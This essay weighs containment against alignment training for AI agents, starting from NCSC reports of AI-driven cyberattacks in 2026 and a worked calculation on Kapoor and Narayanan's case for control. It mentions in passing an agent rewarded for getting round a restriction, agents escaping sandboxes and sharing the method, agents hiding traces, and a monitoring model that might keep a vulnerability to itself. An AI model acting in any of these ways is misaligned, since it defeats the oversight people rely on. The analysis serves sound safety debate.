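On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers were using agent programs written to test a client's defences, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency concluded that best practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

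The NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* says that AI shortens the time an organisation can get away with a mistake. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes.

An earlier campaign supports the finding. Amazon described a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. Krebs on Security reports that when this attacker met a well-defended system, they moved on to an easier one. Good defences fully succeeded for the organisation that had them, but they may just have redirected the attack to others. By contrast, when one organisation patches its machines against a worm, it also protects its neighbours, because a machine that resists infection can't pass the worm on.

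The NCSC's conclusion covers only attacks that the agency has seen, and the present tools are noisy and easy to detect. The agency warns that future tools may be quieter, in which case it would see a smaller share of attacks. People also chose to carry out the attacks it has seen, so these fit the gun comparison better than the worm comparison. Basic security works against them because it doesn't depend on who is trying to get in, so it should also work against an agent that strays from its task. But OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws, which routine patching would not have closed.

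Despite this finding, David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable. A week or so later, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI has changed the risks they face. The two posts are compatible, because good practice still works but neglecting it is riskier than it was a year ago.

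### Changing what the model tends to do

None of these safeguards changes the model, and neither comparison gives a reason to change it. A gun has no dispositions to change. A worm has fixed rules, but its author usually wants it to spread, and defenders can't edit it before its release. But the developer of an AI model generally doesn't want it to attack strangers and can train it not to. In the notation of the agent's loop, containment restricts E, the step that executes a call, while alignment training changes M, the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, so that a harmful call becomes less likely.

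The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models in AISI's test suggests that training can make a large difference. Training can also make behaviour worse, as it did when an agent at OpenAI received a reward for getting round a restriction. Part of alignment is therefore to avoid rewarding such behaviour by accident.

Davies uses his office macro to argue that the large AI companies have the wrong priority. He says their plan to build models that don't go rogue is like assuring the IT department that he will get his code from new friends who aren't practical jokers. The department would much rather he stopped running code he doesn't understand. In his view, the macro and every rogue-agent episode so far went wrong because the loop ran too many times without returning to a person who knew the context.

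Davies admits that the matter isn't so simple. No IT department is in charge of the whole world, and banning agents would mean giving up much more than banning his macro did. It is also possible to both contain agents and train them to behave, though his joke treats these as alternatives. A company can check an accountant's references and still require two signatures on large payments. Making an agent return to a person for approval is a weaker safeguard than Davies implies, because people approve most of what agents ask for, including dangerous commands.

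### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for control

Kapoor and Narayanan put the argument for containment more carefully. They see AI as a powerful but normal technology, and try to find a middle position between two groups. Many people in AI safety regard the incidents of 2026 as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to conceal their reasoning. Many security practitioners think the incidents happened because companies neglected basic precautions.

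Kapoor and Narayanan mostly agree with the practitioners about what went wrong in July. They think OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they reject the idea that 30-year-old security techniques are enough. AI control, their term for security measures designed for agents, is unsolved, and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They want research on better methods, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff use the tools. They claim only that an extra dollar will probably achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

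A small calculation shows what is at stake in this claim. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

N × a × e,

where N is the number of calls that agents make, a is the chance that a call attempts something harmful, and e is the chance that containment fails to stop it. Suppose 1,200 agents make 1,000 calls each, so N is 1.2 million, and one call in 1,000 attempts harm.

| Safeguards | a | e | Harmful actions that get through |
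|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Containment that stops 99 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 12 |
| Alignment that makes attempts 100 times rarer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 12 |
| Both | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.12 |

The calculation treats the two safeguards symmetrically, so it can't show where to spend the next dollar. That depends on which number is cheaper to reduce. In July, e was probably cheaper to reduce, because OpenAI had left an obvious gap and ignored warnings about it. As companies close the obvious gaps, reducing e further will cost more, and that alone may make Kapoor and Narayanan's advice less good.

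The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If one agent finds a way out of a sandbox and describes it on a message board, e rises from 1 in 100 to nearly 1 for every agent that reads the message. Then only a, the agents' tendency to try to escape, limits the damage. Alignment can also fail in many agents at once, because every copy of a model has the same parameters and shares any bad tendency that came from training.

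One clear advantage of containment is that engineers can test it directly. If an agent has no deletion tool, it can't delete anything. Testers can judge a model's tendencies only from its behaviour, and newer Claude models attack less often but also recognise tests more often. Alignment also doesn't help against criminals who retrain an open-weight model.

### Where containment runs out

An agent can do harm using only the permissions its task requires. An email assistant must be able to send messages for its owner, and least privilege can't block cruel or fraudulent messages while allowing helpful ones. The folder agent likewise needs some power over files. Once a person grants that access, the outcome depends on the model's output, or on a second model that checks it.

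Each operator also has to set up containment separately, and operators are often careless. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. This admission weakens their case for preferring control. If OpenAI failed to take such precautions despite its money and expertise, a car-rental software firm or someone running OpenClaw on a laptop will probably do worse. A model with good tendencies keeps them when any of these users runs it, including users who don't know what a sandbox is.

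Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the failures so far have been fairly mild. They note that the agents' conduct became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which gives companies time to improve. That is true of the known cases, but we would not know about an agent that hid its traces well.

The two safeguards are also needed at different times. OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their alignment training and that it deliberately tests their capabilities, so it has to rely mainly on containment during this period. After release it has to rely largely on training, because customers want the agent to have access to their email, databases and websites. OpenAI's plan of November 2026 roughly follows this order, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model,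 and protection against both misuse and misalignment after public release.

Containment increasingly depends on models. Claude Code uses a second model to decide which actions to block, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for vulnerabilities in its sandboxes. If one of these models found a vulnerability and did not report it, the engineers would believe the sandbox was secure. So companies that put containment first will still need some models whose behaviour they can trust.
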